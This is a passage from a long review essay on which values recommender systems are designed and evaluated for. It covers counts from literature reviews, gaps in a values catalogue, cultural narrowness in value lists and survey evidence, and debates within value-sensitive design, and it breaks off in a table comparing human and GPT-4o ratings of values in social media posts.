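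| Standard | 4 | Diversity (62), novelty (15), coverage (12) | 90 | 75 |
| Responsibility | 10 | Transparency (18), trust (18), agency (15) | 88 | 50 |
| User experience | 9 | Changing interests (26), serendipity (20), emotion (15) | 81 | 66 |
| Technical | 5 | Real-time capability (5), utility (5) | 15 | 13 |

"Standard" values are the ones recommender researchers study most often besides accuracy. Four of the groups have similar totals, but the mentions are spread unevenly within groups. Diversity accounts for more than two-thirds of the mentions in the standard group. The editorial group is the largest mainly because of recency and location, which together make up 58 of its 91 mentions. A paper on showing people newer or more local stories therefore counts towards editorial values. Objectivity has six mentions, credibility two and freedom one. Fairness also has six, despite its large literature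 elsewhere.

Diversity probably appears most often because news organisations and policymakers care about it, and Bauer and colleagues wonder whether it is also fairly easy to build into a recommender. Recency is certainly easy to build in, since every article has a date. Bauer and colleagues suggest that democracy and objectivity may appear less often because they are more abstract. Within diversity, researchers have favoured some meanings over others. Variety in topics has 34 mentions and variety in viewpoints has 19, while no other type, such as variety in the gender of the people in the news, has more than five.

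Funding and researchers' interests also affect which values get studied. Natali Helberger, who co-wrote the 2022 catalogue, is one of three researchers tied for the most papers in the sample, with seven each. Several of hers came from a project on personalized news and democracy that the European Research Council funded from 2015 to 2021. If a similar grant had gone to someone working on news and anxiety, the counts might look different. The 40 values don't include well-being, mental health, safety, accessibility, labour or environmental sustainability, though the catalogue has entries for all of them.

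The review also shows who decides what these values mean. Of the 183 papers, 108 develop algorithms, 30 are conceptual, 15 include user studies and five report interviews. Only one of the five interview studies included news readers. The other four were with people who work in news or with politicians and party officials. Responsibility values appear more often in the conceptual papers (19 mentions) than in the algorithmic ones (16), even though there are more than three times as many algorithmic papers. This suggests that researchers find it easier to write about accountability and autonomy than to program them.

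### Claiming a value and testing for clicks

A paper can claim to serve a value without checking that it does. Bauer and colleagues found that measures of predictive accuracy dominated the evaluations, with 115 uses, even though every paper in the sample dealt with some other value. Diversity was a goal of 34 algorithmic papers, but only 11 papers in the sample used intra-list similarity, which is the field's usual measure and the counterpart of the intra-list diversity formula. Some of the others may have measured diversity differently. Offline tests on old data were also much more common (73) than laboratory studies (27) or tests on live services (18).

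Testing on old data is a particular problem for a system that is supposed to change what people read. Suppose a reader clicked eight articles last week, all from one political side. Precision is the share of recommended articles that the reader clicked, so a conventional system that recommends those eight and two others scores 0.8. A second system replaces three of the eight with good articles from the other side that she never saw, and it scores 0.5. She might have enjoyed all three, but the old data contain no clicks on them, so the test penalizes the system for doing what its designers wanted.

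Bauer and colleagues conclude that researchers often test an algorithm for accuracy but not for the value it is supposed to serve. Their case that this happens is convincing, but how often it happens is uncertain because they don't report how many papers measured only accuracy. They also excluded papers whose main contribution was an evaluation method, which would include some of the best work on measuring values. Their search took place three months before the catalogue's preprint, so it can't show whether the catalogue changed anything.

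In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) revisit a 2011 blog post in which Xavier Amatriain accused recommender researchers of misusing statistics. They argue that the field has since built more complicated models on the same weak foundations. They write that fairness and user autonomy are now discussed but are rarely part of a system's design or evaluation. They cite a review of evaluation-focused papers from 2017 to 2022, in which 32% used a single metric and over 70% used three or fewer. An evaluation with three metrics, usually all about accuracy, can't cover most of the values on these lists.

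Part of their explanation is that the field rewards small gains on standard datasets. They say they have several examples of reviewers objecting to studies of people because the studies did not improve an algorithm. The datasets also narrow the choice of values. Many papers use MovieLens, a collection of film ratings. A researcher can use it to calculate how varied a list of films is, but not to find out whether anyone slept badly after watching them.

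This is a position paper for a workshop, and it relies partly on its authors' experience. Its claim that measures such as diversity and fairness remain rare is based on a 2016 survey. Still, Michael Ekstrand co-wrote the catalogue, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate how little people use such values.

Said and colleagues also complain that recommender research neglects the environment. They write that training one deep-learning recommender can take orders of magnitude more energy than a traditional method, and that few papers disclose how much computing they used. The catalogue had already suggested reporting energy use. This is one of the easiest suggestions in the appendix to follow, because it requires neither a survey nor a theory of democracy, so difficulty doesn't explain why it has been neglected.

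### What a newsroom builds

Companies make their choices for reasons other than academic incentives. *Balancing Needs and Values* (Van Es and Nguyen, 2026) studied how a leading Dutch online news platform developed value-driven recommendations, using workshops and interviews with journalists, editors, chief editors and the technical team. The platform tended to prioritise technical aspects that fitted immediate business goals. Van Es and Nguyen attribute this to practical reasons and found no ill intent or unwillingness to explore other values. Some participants also had misconceptions about recommenders, which would make it harder for them to argue for a different design.

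This is one platform, but an earlier case looks similar. For *Safeguarding the Journalistic DNA* (2021), Bastian, Helberger and Makhortykh interviewed staff at a Dutch and a Swiss quality newspaper. The staff wanted recommenders to respect transparency, diversity, editorial autonomy, a broad range of information, personal relevance, usability and surprise. Lu and colleagues left diversity out of their live test at the same Dutch newspaper because it would have slowed the pages down. Nobody there had decided that diversity was unimportant, which shows that a value can be left out when the software is built even if nobody rejects it. A longer list of values would not have prevented this.

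Neither study of newsroom staff could show what readers thought was missing. Readers may care about things that editors take for granted, such as whether they can follow an article without having read earlier coverage.

### Concerns and people without an entry

Some omissions are visible only when the catalogue is compared with concerns that people raise about platforms. The table below compares such concerns with the catalogue's table of values and its appendix. Stray and colleagues mention several of these concerns elsewhere in the article. The comparison depends on how one interprets the entries, and a generous reader could read some of them more broadly.

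| Concern or group | Closest entry | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Creators' income | Fairness, labour | How much creators earn and how secure it is |
| Moderators' working conditions | Labour, mental health | People who work for the platform |
| Children | Safety, which suggests parental controls | How privacy, control and autonomy should change with age |
| People who don't use the platform | Fairness, which mentions stakeholders | Their privacy and health |
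| Ownership and market power | Accountability | Whether users and creators have anywhere else to go |
| Animals | Safety, which mentions "living beings" | Any indicator or design that concerns them |

The catalogue comes closest to covering creators, because its discussion of fairness includes the exposure and benefit they receive. But creators can lose income without losing exposure. Suppose a music service pays $4 per thousand plays, and two bands get 100,000 plays each, so each earns $400. If the service halves its rate, each band earns $200, but their exposure is still equal and no measure of fair exposure will change. The entry on labour doesn't cover creators' income either, because the only design it gives is for helping users find jobs.

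Alaqabawy, Satwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *It's just a robot that looks at numbers* that research on news recommendation concentrates on usefulness to readers and leaves out professional journalists, and that this omission diminishes the value of journalists' work and perspectives. When a recommender ranks a salaried reporter's investigation low, she may lose no money, but she loses readers and perhaps her editor's support for the next investigation.

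Moderators are a harder case because protecting them can conflict with protecting users. Under safety, the catalogue suggests moderating hate speech and letting users report harmful content. Software does much of this work, but when a person has to review a reported video, protecting users means exposing that person to content that may be harmful. The catalogue's bibliography includes Arsht and Etcovitch's *The human cost of online content moderation* (2018), so its compilers knew of the problem. Much of what the catalogue suggests, such as captions, has little to do with ranking, so it would be inconsistent to exclude moderators' conditions on the grounds that they are a matter for employment law and not for recommender design.

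A list of values doesn't necessarily need separate entries for children, who need privacy, safety and friends as adults do. But a value may call for different designs at different ages. Parental controls are reasonable for a six-year-old, but a gay 15-year-old whose parents can see everything he watches has less privacy and may be less safe as a result. An age column in the appendix would therefore help designers more than an entry called "children". Researchers have begun to study young audiences separately. Ungruh, Al Nahadi and Pera (2025), for instance, looked for stereotypes in recommendations that may reach children.

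The catalogue's main text discusses non-users, such as people in a formerly obscure place to which a recommender sends crowds, but the appendix mostly leaves them out. Fourteen of its 31 interpretations describe what a platform owes to users, including those for privacy, mental health and physical health. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025), which Ekstrand also co-wrote, discusses the "subjects" whom an item is about. For example, police might arrest a man whom a court later acquits. If reports of the arrest still attract clicks, a recommender may keep showing them to his neighbours. The reports are accurate, and he may never have opened the app. The catalogue's privacy entry quotes a general right to private life, but it asks platforms to let *users* decide what happens to their data.

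*Recommending With, Not For* also describes an argument by Burke and Sylvester (2024) that designers should consider relationships between groups, such as readers and authors, as well as each group's interests. A list of separate values doesn't capture these relationships well. A local reader who has trusted one columnist for 20 years might instead be shown equally informative articles by strangers. The reader would lose that relationship, but an assessment of each value on the list would show no decline.

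Market power is a different problem because it can grow while a platform's design stays the same. If one company bought every large social media service and left the rankings alone, hardly any of the catalogue's indicators would change. But the company could alter what billions of people see the following week, and users who disliked the result would have no other large service to switch to. The article says that a streaming platform should give less popular musicians enough exposure to make staying worthwhile, but that would do little to protect musicians who likewise had no alternative.

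One reason to leave ownership out of the catalogue is that a ranking team can't break up the company it works for. That makes sense for a list of design options, but less for a vocabulary that policymakers are supposed to share, because policymakers can break up companies. Another possible reason is that ownership is only a condition that helps or hinders liberty and accountability, and not a value itself. This reason is weaker, since the catalogue includes other means to those ends, such as transparency.

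The underlying definition of values is what people consider important, so an animal's suffering counts only when some person cares about it. But a recommender system can harm animals, for example by rewarding videos of staged rescues, which would encourage people to put animals in danger to film them. The safety entry mentions "living beings", which includes animals, but its indicator, trust between people, does not measure harm to them.

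### When an omission matters

Stray and colleagues can defend these omissions because they aimed for a reasonably broad list that would let discussion move forward, not a complete one. Further candidates are easy to find. For example, *Beyond clicks! Value-driven recommendations*, a project by two of the 2024 reviewers with the Dutch publisher DPG Media, names understandable news, which has no entry of its own in the catalogue. Adding a row for every such proposal would soon make the list too long to use.

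This is a good answer to the complaint that the list is short, but it doesn't explain why these values are on it and others are not, because people who make an incomplete list still choose what to include. *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022), another list from the same period, also warns that values may be missing. It considers only practitioners and users, on the grounds that all industrial recommenders have both. Its focus groups included practitioners, researchers and frequent customers of platforms where people order offline goods and services through an app. Such platforms also need merchants, and often couriers, but the groups had no places reserved for them.

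How much an omission matters depends on how people use the list. A designer who uses the catalogue as a source of ideas loses little when a value is missing, because she can add it herself. The omission matters more if an auditor uses the catalogue as a checklist. A company that has just doubled its moderators' workload may then get a clean report, because the catalogue has no entry on moderators. If the checklist also determines budgets, staff have a reason to stop working on anything that isn't on it. People are more likely to treat this catalogue as complete than a list of five values, because 32 entries under six themes look thorough.

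The harm from leaving out a value also depends on the service. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* contrasts music streaming, where the risks may be acceptable, with job and medical recommendations, which could do substantial harm to some groups. If a job recommender leaves out a value, for example, people with a disability might never see a vacancy they could have filled. It also matters whether the people affected can object. Musicians with a large following can complain publicly about their pay, while a man in an old crime report may not know why his neighbours keep seeing it.

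Some of the gaps would be easy to close. Replacing "users" with "people affected" in the fourteen interpretations would include moderators under mental health and the acquitted man under privacy without adding any entries. The revised entries would be harder to satisfy, since a company can survey its users much more easily than everyone its recommendations affect. Creators' pay and market power would still need separate entries.

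## Are the lists culturally narrow?

A list of values can be culturally narrow because its compilers consulted people from only a few countries, took their concepts from only a few intellectual traditions, or responded to problems that matter more in some places than in others. A list can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a panel from thirty countries might still describe every value in the terms of American psychology. Values chosen by people from one place may also turn out to be shared everywhere.

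Most of the published criticism of cultural narrowness concerns neighbouring fields, such as psychology, AI ethics and human-computer interaction. Stray and colleagues make the plainest admission about a recommender list, that nearly everyone at their workshop was based in the United States. They also write that the importance of the catalogue's societal values "varies considerably from one culture to another".

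### Who was asked

*WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) repeats an estimate that 96% of psychology's samples come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) populations, which make up 12% of humanity. In human-computer interaction, 73% of participant samples in papers from the leading conference, CHI, between 2016 and 2020 were Western, according to *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023). Convenience probably explains much of this, since *WEIRD FAccTs* reports that 81% of CHI papers studied people in the country where the researchers worked. In research on AI systems that explain their decisions, more than 80% of the papers that gave enough information to tell had only WEIRD participants, according to *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024).

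None of these figures is about recommenders specifically. The closest equivalent is *Whom do Explanations Serve?* (2024), a review of 124 papers that tested recommender explanations on users. Of the 74 studies that reported where their participants lived, 24 recruited in the United States and six in China, the next most common country. Of the 7,646 participants whose country the reviewers could identify, 3,381 (44%) lived in the United States and 967 in Japan, the next largest group. Africa, Latin America, Eastern Europe and South-East Asia were poorly represented. Only one paper tested whether location changed how people reacted to explanations, and it found effects on trust among participants in France, Japan and the United States. The review covers a single subfield, and more than half of all participants were in studies that didn't report a location, so the true imbalance could be larger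 or smaller.

A paper can also use a national sample to make a claim about people in general. *People Think That Social Media Platforms Do (but Should Not) Amplify Divisive Content* (Rathje, Robertson and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans. According to the Association for Psychological Science's summary, participants thought that outrage and misinformation were likely to go viral but shouldn't, and that accurate and nuanced content should go viral but wouldn't. Most participants agreed, whatever their politics. This is good evidence about Americans, and the title would have been more accurate if it had said "Americans" instead of "People".

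The American workshop probably didn't keep many values out of the catalogue, because the team also drew on existing documents and accepted anything a participant mentioned. It probably affected emphasis more. A workshop in Seoul or Lagos might have discussed tradition and duty at greater length, but nobody has tested this.

### Three additions in one row

Stray and colleagues tried to offset the bias by reading about Shannon Vallor's virtues, the ethic of care and African philosophy. They cite the sources for all three in the appendix row for care, compassion and empathy.

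Vallor's *Technology and the Virtues* (2016) draws on Aristotle, Confucianism and Buddhism to ask what kind of character people need to live well with technologies whose effects they can't foresee. She lists twelve virtues: honesty, self-control, humility, justice, courage, empathy, care, civility, flexibility, perspective, magnanimity and technomoral wisdom. Only care and empathy appear by name in the catalogue. Justice and civility have rough counterparts in fairness and constructive discourse, but humility and courage have none. One reason may be that virtues are traits of people, whereas most of the catalogue's interpretations describe what a platform should do, and it is hard to say what humility would mean for a ranking system.

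The ethic of care grew out of work in the early 1980s by two American scholars, Carol Gilligan and Nel Noddings. Gilligan objected to theories of moral development that treated reasoning from impartial principles as the most mature kind. Care ethicists start from the fact that everyone depends on other people at some point, and argue that we have responsibilities to the particular people who depend on us. In their view, a father whose child is ill does not have to weigh her needs as a stranger would. This is a useful correction to moral theories that imagine everyone as an independent adult, but it does little to correct an American bias.

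Ubuntu is a southern African idea, and the saying the catalogue quotes is usually translated as "a person is a person through other persons". African philosophers disagree about how much being a person depends on the community. Ifeanyi Menkiti, from Nigeria, argued in 1984 that in traditional African thought people become persons by taking on obligations in a community, so someone can fail at being a person. Kwame Gyekye, from Ghana, replied that this gave the community too much authority. He agreed that people are social by nature but held that individuals also have their own worth and rights. The appendix gives the saying in a single clause and covers neither position.

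Confucianism appears briefly in the same row and again under tradition, where the appendix lists "rituals or conventional norms" as one of the five central Confucian virtues. The Chinese word, *li*, covers everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies such as funerals. In the *Analects*, practising *li* teaches people to respect others and to act well as children, friends or rulers, so it matters as moral training and not only because it is old. The row's indicator, the share of locally produced content, does not measure this. For example, a Japanese documentary about honouring ancestors would lower the figure on a South Korean service.

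Adding books was better than doing nothing, because a reader who follows the citations will find ideas that the workshop might never have raised. But the team didn't add any participants. An African or Chinese participant could have objected to how the appendix defined privacy or agency, and said that a percentage of local content was a poor measure of ritual.

### Can an entry represent a relational person?

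In the row on care, the indicator is the Empathy Quotient, which Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright developed to compare adults with and without Asperger syndrome. It gives each individual a score, but the ethic of care and Ubuntu are about relationships, which individual scores can miss. For example, two brothers could both score high even if they hadn't spoken to each other for ten years.

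Every entry in the catalogue is one good among 32, and a team can give up some of it for more of another. On a strong relational view, however, relationships are part of what makes someone a person, so they affect what the other 31 entries mean. A different questionnaire would not solve this problem. Under the privacy entry, for example, users should be allowed to decide whether a platform collects their data. If a woman uploads photographs of a family wedding, the usual reading is that she controls her account and her relatives control theirs. On a relational reading, the family has a shared interest in the photographs that no member can sign away alone. The agency entry, which is about helping users achieve their goals, raises a similar question. If a man's feed keeps offering him jobs abroad, whether leaving would be good for him may depend partly on what would happen to the parents and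 children who rely on him.

An individualist can reply that people already take their families into account, and that a utility function can include this:

u₁ = s₁ + a × s₂

Here s₁ is how well the man's own life goes, s₂ is how well his mother's life goes, and a is how much he cares about her. The formula handles ordinary affection well enough. But if he stops caring, a falls to zero, and his mother's life no longer affects the calculation of what is good for him. The formula doesn't count this as a loss. For Menkiti, a son who felt no obligation to his mother would be falling short as a person, so a can't just be a matter of taste. A designer could set a minimum value for a, but would then be deciding what sons owe their mothers.

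This disagreement matters less often in practice than one might expect, because people with opposite views about what a person is can both want a feed that shows them news of their grandmother. The contrast between the West and everywhere else is too simple, since many feminist philosophers in the West hold that people become autonomous through their relationships. The catalogue's definition of a value also covers what a "group of people" considers important, so it can include values that a group holds together.

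The appendix makes little use of that room, since most of its indicators for well-being are questionnaires that people answer about themselves. A team that took the relational view seriously would do more by changing the measures in several rows than by adding an entry called "Ubuntu". It could ask both people in a friendship whether they are on better terms, or ask both sides of a neighbourhood dispute whether they settled it. It could also let families set joint rules for photographs that show several members.

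### How universal is Schwartz's circle?

Other teams make stronger claims than the catalogue does. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues describe Schwartz's values as "universally recognized". Kolluri and colleagues write that the value systems of Rokeach, Maslow and Hofstede are "comprehensive across cultural and temporal contexts", citing a 2012 article by Schwartz. That article is an overview of Schwartz's own theory, so it can't show that Maslow's hierarchy is complete. The evidence for Schwartz's theory is much better.

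Schwartz claims that values form the same circle of neighbours and opposites for people everywhere, but that people give them different priorities. Researchers test the theory by asking people how important each value is to them. If it is right, someone who rates achievement unusually highly should tend to rate power highly too, and to rate caring for others lower. In the 2012 article, Schwartz reported that findings from 82 countries supported the theory.

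Schwartz, Melech and colleagues reported in 2001 that about 5% of samples had not shown the expected pattern. They blamed the questionnaire, in which people rated abstract terms, and wrote a more concrete one, in which people read descriptions of imaginary people and say how similar they are to each. With the new questionnaire, the pattern appeared in a national sample of South Africans and among Ugandan girls aged 13 and 14. This is strong evidence that the circle is not peculiar to Western students. A theory is hard to refute if its supporters can always blame the questionnaire, but here they tested that explanation and it held up.

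Priorities are hard to compare between countries. In 2008, Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz examined answers from 20 countries in the European Social Survey. The questions were related to the underlying values in similar ways in every country, although some neighbouring values were too close to separate. But people in different countries who held a value equally strongly did not always give the same answers. If tradition scores an average of 4.6 in one country and 4.2 in another, the gap may reflect a difference in values or only in how people respond to the questions. The evidence that countries share a structure of values is therefore in some ways stronger than the evidence that their priorities differ.

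Neither kind of study shows that the theory includes every important value, because people can only rate what the questionnaire asks about. In 1987, researchers led by Michael Bond instead began by asking Chinese scholars to name fundamental Chinese values, then gave a list of 40 to students in 22 countries. Three of the four resulting dimensions resembled ones Hofstede had found using a Western questionnaire. The fourth, which combined persistence, thrift and respect for ordered relationships, was new. A team in Nairobi or Jakarta that compiled a list for recommenders without first seeing the catalogue might also produce mostly familiar values with some additions.

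### Values in four Asian societies

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, who recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. They studied what language models should aim for when answering people from a particular culture, not feeds.

Participants filled in a 21-question version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They then chose realistic situations that they thought were important and distinctive in their own culture, and ranked the values that should guide a response. They could add a value that was missing from the options. A language model then mapped the values they had chosen onto the ten basic values in Schwartz's original theory (he later divided them into 19).

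The researchers then checked whether the questionnaire predicted what people prioritized in a situation. For example, if a woman's answers put conformity above self-direction, they checked whether she also ranked them that way when advising someone about a career. Across all such pairs of values, the questionnaire gave the right order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Priorities also depended on the topic. Self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity in personal life choices (0.361 against 0.115), but conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153).

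This is a problem for value-based feeds. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues argue that designers can ask people about Schwartz's values in general terms and then apply the answers to social media. But a man who rates tradition highly may want plenty of it in posts about festivals and none in posts about his daughter's education. The 53% is a rough figure, because the language model may have mapped some answers wrongly and short questionnaires are imprecise. A person's own profile did predict better than the profile of someone with very different values, so the questionnaire was measuring something, though it gave the researchers very little information about particular cases.

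The study is weaker evidence that Schwartz's dimensions cover what people in these societies value. Before showing participants the situations, Yao and colleagues used a language model to remove those that did not engage the dimensions of Schwartz, Hofstede or two similar frameworks. Participants were therefore unlikely to see a situation that mainly concerned some other value. Their answers may fit the dimensions well partly because the researchers had selected situations that engaged them.

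Answers that fit under the same heading can reflect different concerns. A participant in Singapore and another in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The Singaporean cared about whether information was accurate and verifiable, while the Chinese participant was concerned about public safety and social order. Both answers would fit under accuracy in the catalogue, but the two people might well disagree about a true report that could start a panic. A designer who knew only that both supported that entry would have no reason to expect the disagreement.

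Priorities differ within societies too. The average difference between demographic groups in the same society was 0.306 on the researchers' scale, not far below the 0.354 between societies. A feed built for "Japanese values" would therefore suit many people in Japan badly. The results also depended on whether participants described their own values or those they thought their community held. When language models answered as participants, their answers were usually closer to the values people attributed to their community than to those people held themselves, and closer to the views of adults under 45 than to those of older people. A company therefore can't make up for a narrow list by asking a language model what people in a particular country value.

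### What users in different countries want

The best argument that the lists are not culturally narrow is that people in very different countries want much the same things from platforms. *A cross-country examination of normative expectations of social media platforms* (Stroud, Wilner and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 20-country survey behind the Civic Signals. It found that the country people lived in was related to what they thought platforms should do, but only weakly. Knowing that someone lives in Brazil or Japan does little to help predict how important she thinks reliable information is.

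When the researchers combined the answers by country, the countries did form clusters, which were most closely related to individualism, Hofstede's measure of how far a society expects people to look after themselves instead of relying on a close group. Such clusters can form even if the effects are small, because national averages can differ consistently by a few points while people within each country differ by much more. Small effects can also change a ranking. If 62% of people in one country think safety is important and 60% say the same of reliable information, the order would be reversed in a country where the figures were 60% and 62%, although the two populations want nearly the same thing.

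Research on moderation also suggests that people share broad values but set different limits. The University of Oxford's *Majority support moderation on social media platforms, global survey shows* reports that most people, including Americans, want platforms to restrict physical threats and defamation. But Northeastern University's *Free speech on social media doesn't mean the same thing around the world* reports that people in Britain, South Korea and Mexico favoured stricter moderation than Americans did. Chung and Wihbey's *Social media regulation, third-person effect, and public views* (2024) says surveys in the same four countries ran from April to September 2021, so opinions may have changed since. The catalogue doesn't rank safety against expression, so it doesn't impose the American balance between them. A company might still do so if its American staff decide what counts as "unduly"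 suppressing a post.

People also disagree within countries. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) showed people in ten countries a standardized example of hate speech and found that their politics and attitudes to free speech helped predict whether they wanted it moderated. Sometimes a Western country stands out. *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024) asked 6,217 people in Brazil, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States whether they would switch off personalized recommendations. About 20% said they would, and Germans were particularly inclined to.

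The complaint that American problems set the agenda has better support. Pew Research Center's *Social Media Seen as Mostly Good for Democracy Across Many Nations* reports that a median of 57% of people across 19 advanced economies said social media had been more good than bad for their democracy, compared with only 34% in the United States. Stray and colleagues discuss Myanmar and Bosnia and Herzegovina, but much of their section on public discourse concerns polarization and misinformation, which are prominent worries in American debate. A group from a country where most people think social media has helped democracy might have spent longer on how a recommender could do more good.

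Payal Arora, who studies digital culture, thinks this pessimism is a Western habit. *The privilege of pessimism* (Arora, 2025) argues that many young people in the Global South, where most of the world's young people live, are hopeful about technology because it gives them a little more freedom to find pleasure, leisure and room to develop. Her *From Pessimism to Promise* makes a similar case based on fieldwork in countries including Brazil, India and Bangladesh, and *Geography of digital hope* adds new livelihoods and ways of caring for others to the reasons for hope. The catalogue has entries for most of these, though it has little on entertainment and labour. Arora's work is a useful corrective, but people can be hopeful about a cheap smartphone and still be dissatisfied with what their feed shows them.

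Audits in Africa have found problems that a team in California might not think to look for. CcHUB, a technology and innovation organisation founded in Lagos, ran test accounts on X for 75 days in Kenya, Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda. Political posts were 2.5 to 3.6 times as visible as other posts, and even accounts set up with no interest in politics were shown a lot of political content. Test accounts can't show how much politics Kenyans or Ugandans want to see, but a feed can have too much political content as well as too little variety. A study by Nigatu and colleagues, described in *AutoLike* (2025), found that YouTube could recommend sexual content to people in Ethiopia who had searched for something as harmless as a television programme.

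Neither problem calls for a new value, since control and safety already cover them. The catalogue's headings seem to apply across cultures better than its indicators and designs do. An Ethiopian team could adopt the entry on safety as it stands, but it could not learn what YouTube shows after a search for a television programme by asking whether most people can be trusted. It would need to run its own searches in the languages its users speak.

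## Can one fixed list serve everyone?

Some researchers argue that designers who start from a list of values have decided what to look for before they have met anyone who will use the system. Adding entries to the catalogue, rewriting definitions or inviting people from more countries could fill many of its gaps, but would not answer this objection. The argument began within value-sensitive design, more than a decade before the catalogue.

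### The argument within value-sensitive design

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, the founding chapter of the method, Friedman, Kahn and Borning listed 13 values that system design often affects, including privacy, trust, autonomy, informed consent, courtesy and calmness. They offered the list as a prompt for designers and did not claim it was complete.

According to the Public Sphere Project's *Value Sensitive Design*, however, the method holds that some values, such as justice, welfare and human dignity, have moral standing whether or not a particular group accepts them. For example, slavery is not acceptable just because a society that practises it believes in it. The method allows that these values can take very different forms in different cultures and periods.

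*Values as Lived Experience* (Le Dantec, Poole and Wyche, 2009) argues that researchers who classify values before doing fieldwork will tend to notice whatever fits the classification. It recommends starting with people's lives and working out from there what they value. In one of its case studies, homeless people photographed their surroundings and talked about the pictures with the researchers. A man might explain, for instance, that his phone matters because callers can't tell he is living in a shelter. A researcher with a list would probably file this under privacy, and might miss that he mainly wants employers to take him seriously.

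This objection applies to the lists for recommenders. Participants in the catalogue's workshop discussed values that the team had already collected, and respondents to the Civic Signals survey rated 14 items that other people had written.

In *Next Steps for Value Sensitive Design*, Borning and Muller (2012) argued that the method claimed too much and that this discouraged people from using it, although Alan Borning had co-written its founding chapter. They recommended softening its position on universal values and presenting lists in context, so that readers would know whose concerns a list reflected. They also wanted published studies to make clearer what participants had said and what the researchers' own positions were.

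The catalogue does fairly well by this standard. Stray and colleagues took their definition of a value from Borning and Muller's article. They say their list is not universal and that even their broad group of authors can't represent the whole field. The catalogue does less well at including participants' voices, because its table of values doesn't show what anyone at the workshop said about an entry.

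In *Values as Hypotheses*, JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves (2015) went further and objected to the whole practice of identifying values and then applying them, even if the values come from careful fieldwork. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, they proposed treating a value as a hypothesis that helps people examine a situation and their options. Suppose the nurses at a town's hospital go on strike, and the editors of the local news site decide that readers need more diversity. They recommend columns from both national parties. Hardly anyone reads them, and several readers write in to ask why nobody has talked to the night staff. Under the usual approach, the editors would conclude that their diversity feature had failed, but if they treat diversity as a hypothesis, they have learned something about what it means in this dispute and can try again.

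That is a good description of how thoughtful editors work, but it is harder to apply to ranking software, which has to sort tonight's stories by some number. Treating the number as provisional helps only if somebody has the time and authority to change it. The editors also need a way to tell whether the second attempt was better than the first, and they will probably rely on other values to judge that. Under this view, the initial hypothesis could still come from a list.

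### Why designers might still want a list

The best defence of a list is that it reminds people of values they might overlook. A team building a music service will think of enjoyment, but might not think of listeners with hearing loss until they see "accessibility" on a list. Fieldwork doesn't always solve this, because the people in the field overlook things too.

The members of a group may also agree on something objectionable. For example, everyone on a neighbourhood app might want the feed to highlight posts about "suspicious" strangers. A researcher who reported only what the members valued would have no reason to question this. A designer with fairness on her list would at least ask about the strangers, who include delivery drivers and visiting relatives whom the researcher would never have interviewed. This is the practical advantage of the original claim that some values hold whatever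 a group thinks. A designer can use the list as a reminder to ask such questions without accepting that claim.

Designers can also reduce the risk that a list will narrow the answers they get by asking open questions before showing it. When Bastian and colleagues interviewed 17 staff at two newspapers in 2018 and 2019, they first asked which values a news recommender should reflect. They then handed over 34 cards, each printed with one value, and asked people to pick the most important. The open questions let people answer in their own terms, and the cards brought up values that nobody had mentioned. A company could follow the same order at almost no cost.

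### One word, several meanings

The same interviews show that people can agree a value belongs on a list and still mean different things by it. The newspapers were the Dutch financial paper *Het Financieele Dagblad* (FD) and *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ), a Swiss daily with broader coverage. Many of the staff thought trust was important, but data scientists connected it with handling readers' data responsibly, user-experience researchers with transparency, and journalists and project managers with the quality of the journalism. A newspaper that resolved to "build trust" could therefore spend money on data security, on explanations beside each recommendation or on more reporters, and some of its staff would disagree with any of these choices.

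Interviewees also differed on transparency, but not by job. Some thought it was enough to tell readers that the selection was personalized. Others wanted to explain what data the newspaper used, how the software worked, or why the newspaper had a recommender.

Staff also disagreed about priorities. Some journalists thought a newspaper should give everyone an overview of what matters, and that personalization might weaken this. A product owner at FD, who saw it as a paper for a specific group of readers, suggested that this concern didn't apply there: "We do not have a public role." A journalist at the same paper hoped that personalized news would not become too personal, while the data scientists and product managers saw personal relevance as the reason for having a recommender.

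The word "impartial" can support opposite decisions, as a case from a Dutch newsroom shows. The newsroom had investigated misconduct by the head of a large company. The editors were satisfied with the facts and had heard both sides, but some doubted whether the publicity was proportionate, because it would destroy his career. In print, they could place such a story less prominently or leave out the large photograph. A recommender that ranks stories by expected interest would probably put it near the top. An interviewee asked whether the editors or the recommender would be more impartial. Either could reasonably be called impartial, because the software would treat the story like any other, while the editors would consider its effect on the man.

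The study is small, and all seven journalists worked at FD, so it can't separate differences between newspapers from differences between jobs. Most interviewees agreed on a core set of values for recommenders, including diversity and transparency, but they disagreed more about what those values required. Bastian and colleagues conclude that no "one-size-fits-all algorithmic solution" exists and that each news organisation should work out its own core values.

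The cards carried no definitions because the researchers wanted to hear how people understood the words. The interviews therefore show that people understand a word differently when it has no definition, but not that they would still disagree after reading a good one. The catalogue does provide definitions, so its authors could say they designed it to prevent this confusion.

### Do people see the same values in the same post?

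In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) trained people in what the words meant before asking them to rate posts from X. The posts came from the feeds of 281 Americans, who installed a browser extension that collected them. The team chose about 5,200, deliberately including some that seemed to express rarer values. Another 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts for Schwartz's 19 values, on a scale from 0 to 6. Before starting, they practised on four invented posts and took a test on four more. Anyone who got fewer than two right could not continue.

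For each post, the researchers compared two people's rankings of the 19 values using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. They compared people's rankings with those of several versions of the language model GPT-4o in the same way.

| One person's ratings compared with | Average correlation |
|---|---|
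| The unmodified language model | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people who rated the post | 0.260 |
| The model after training on posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
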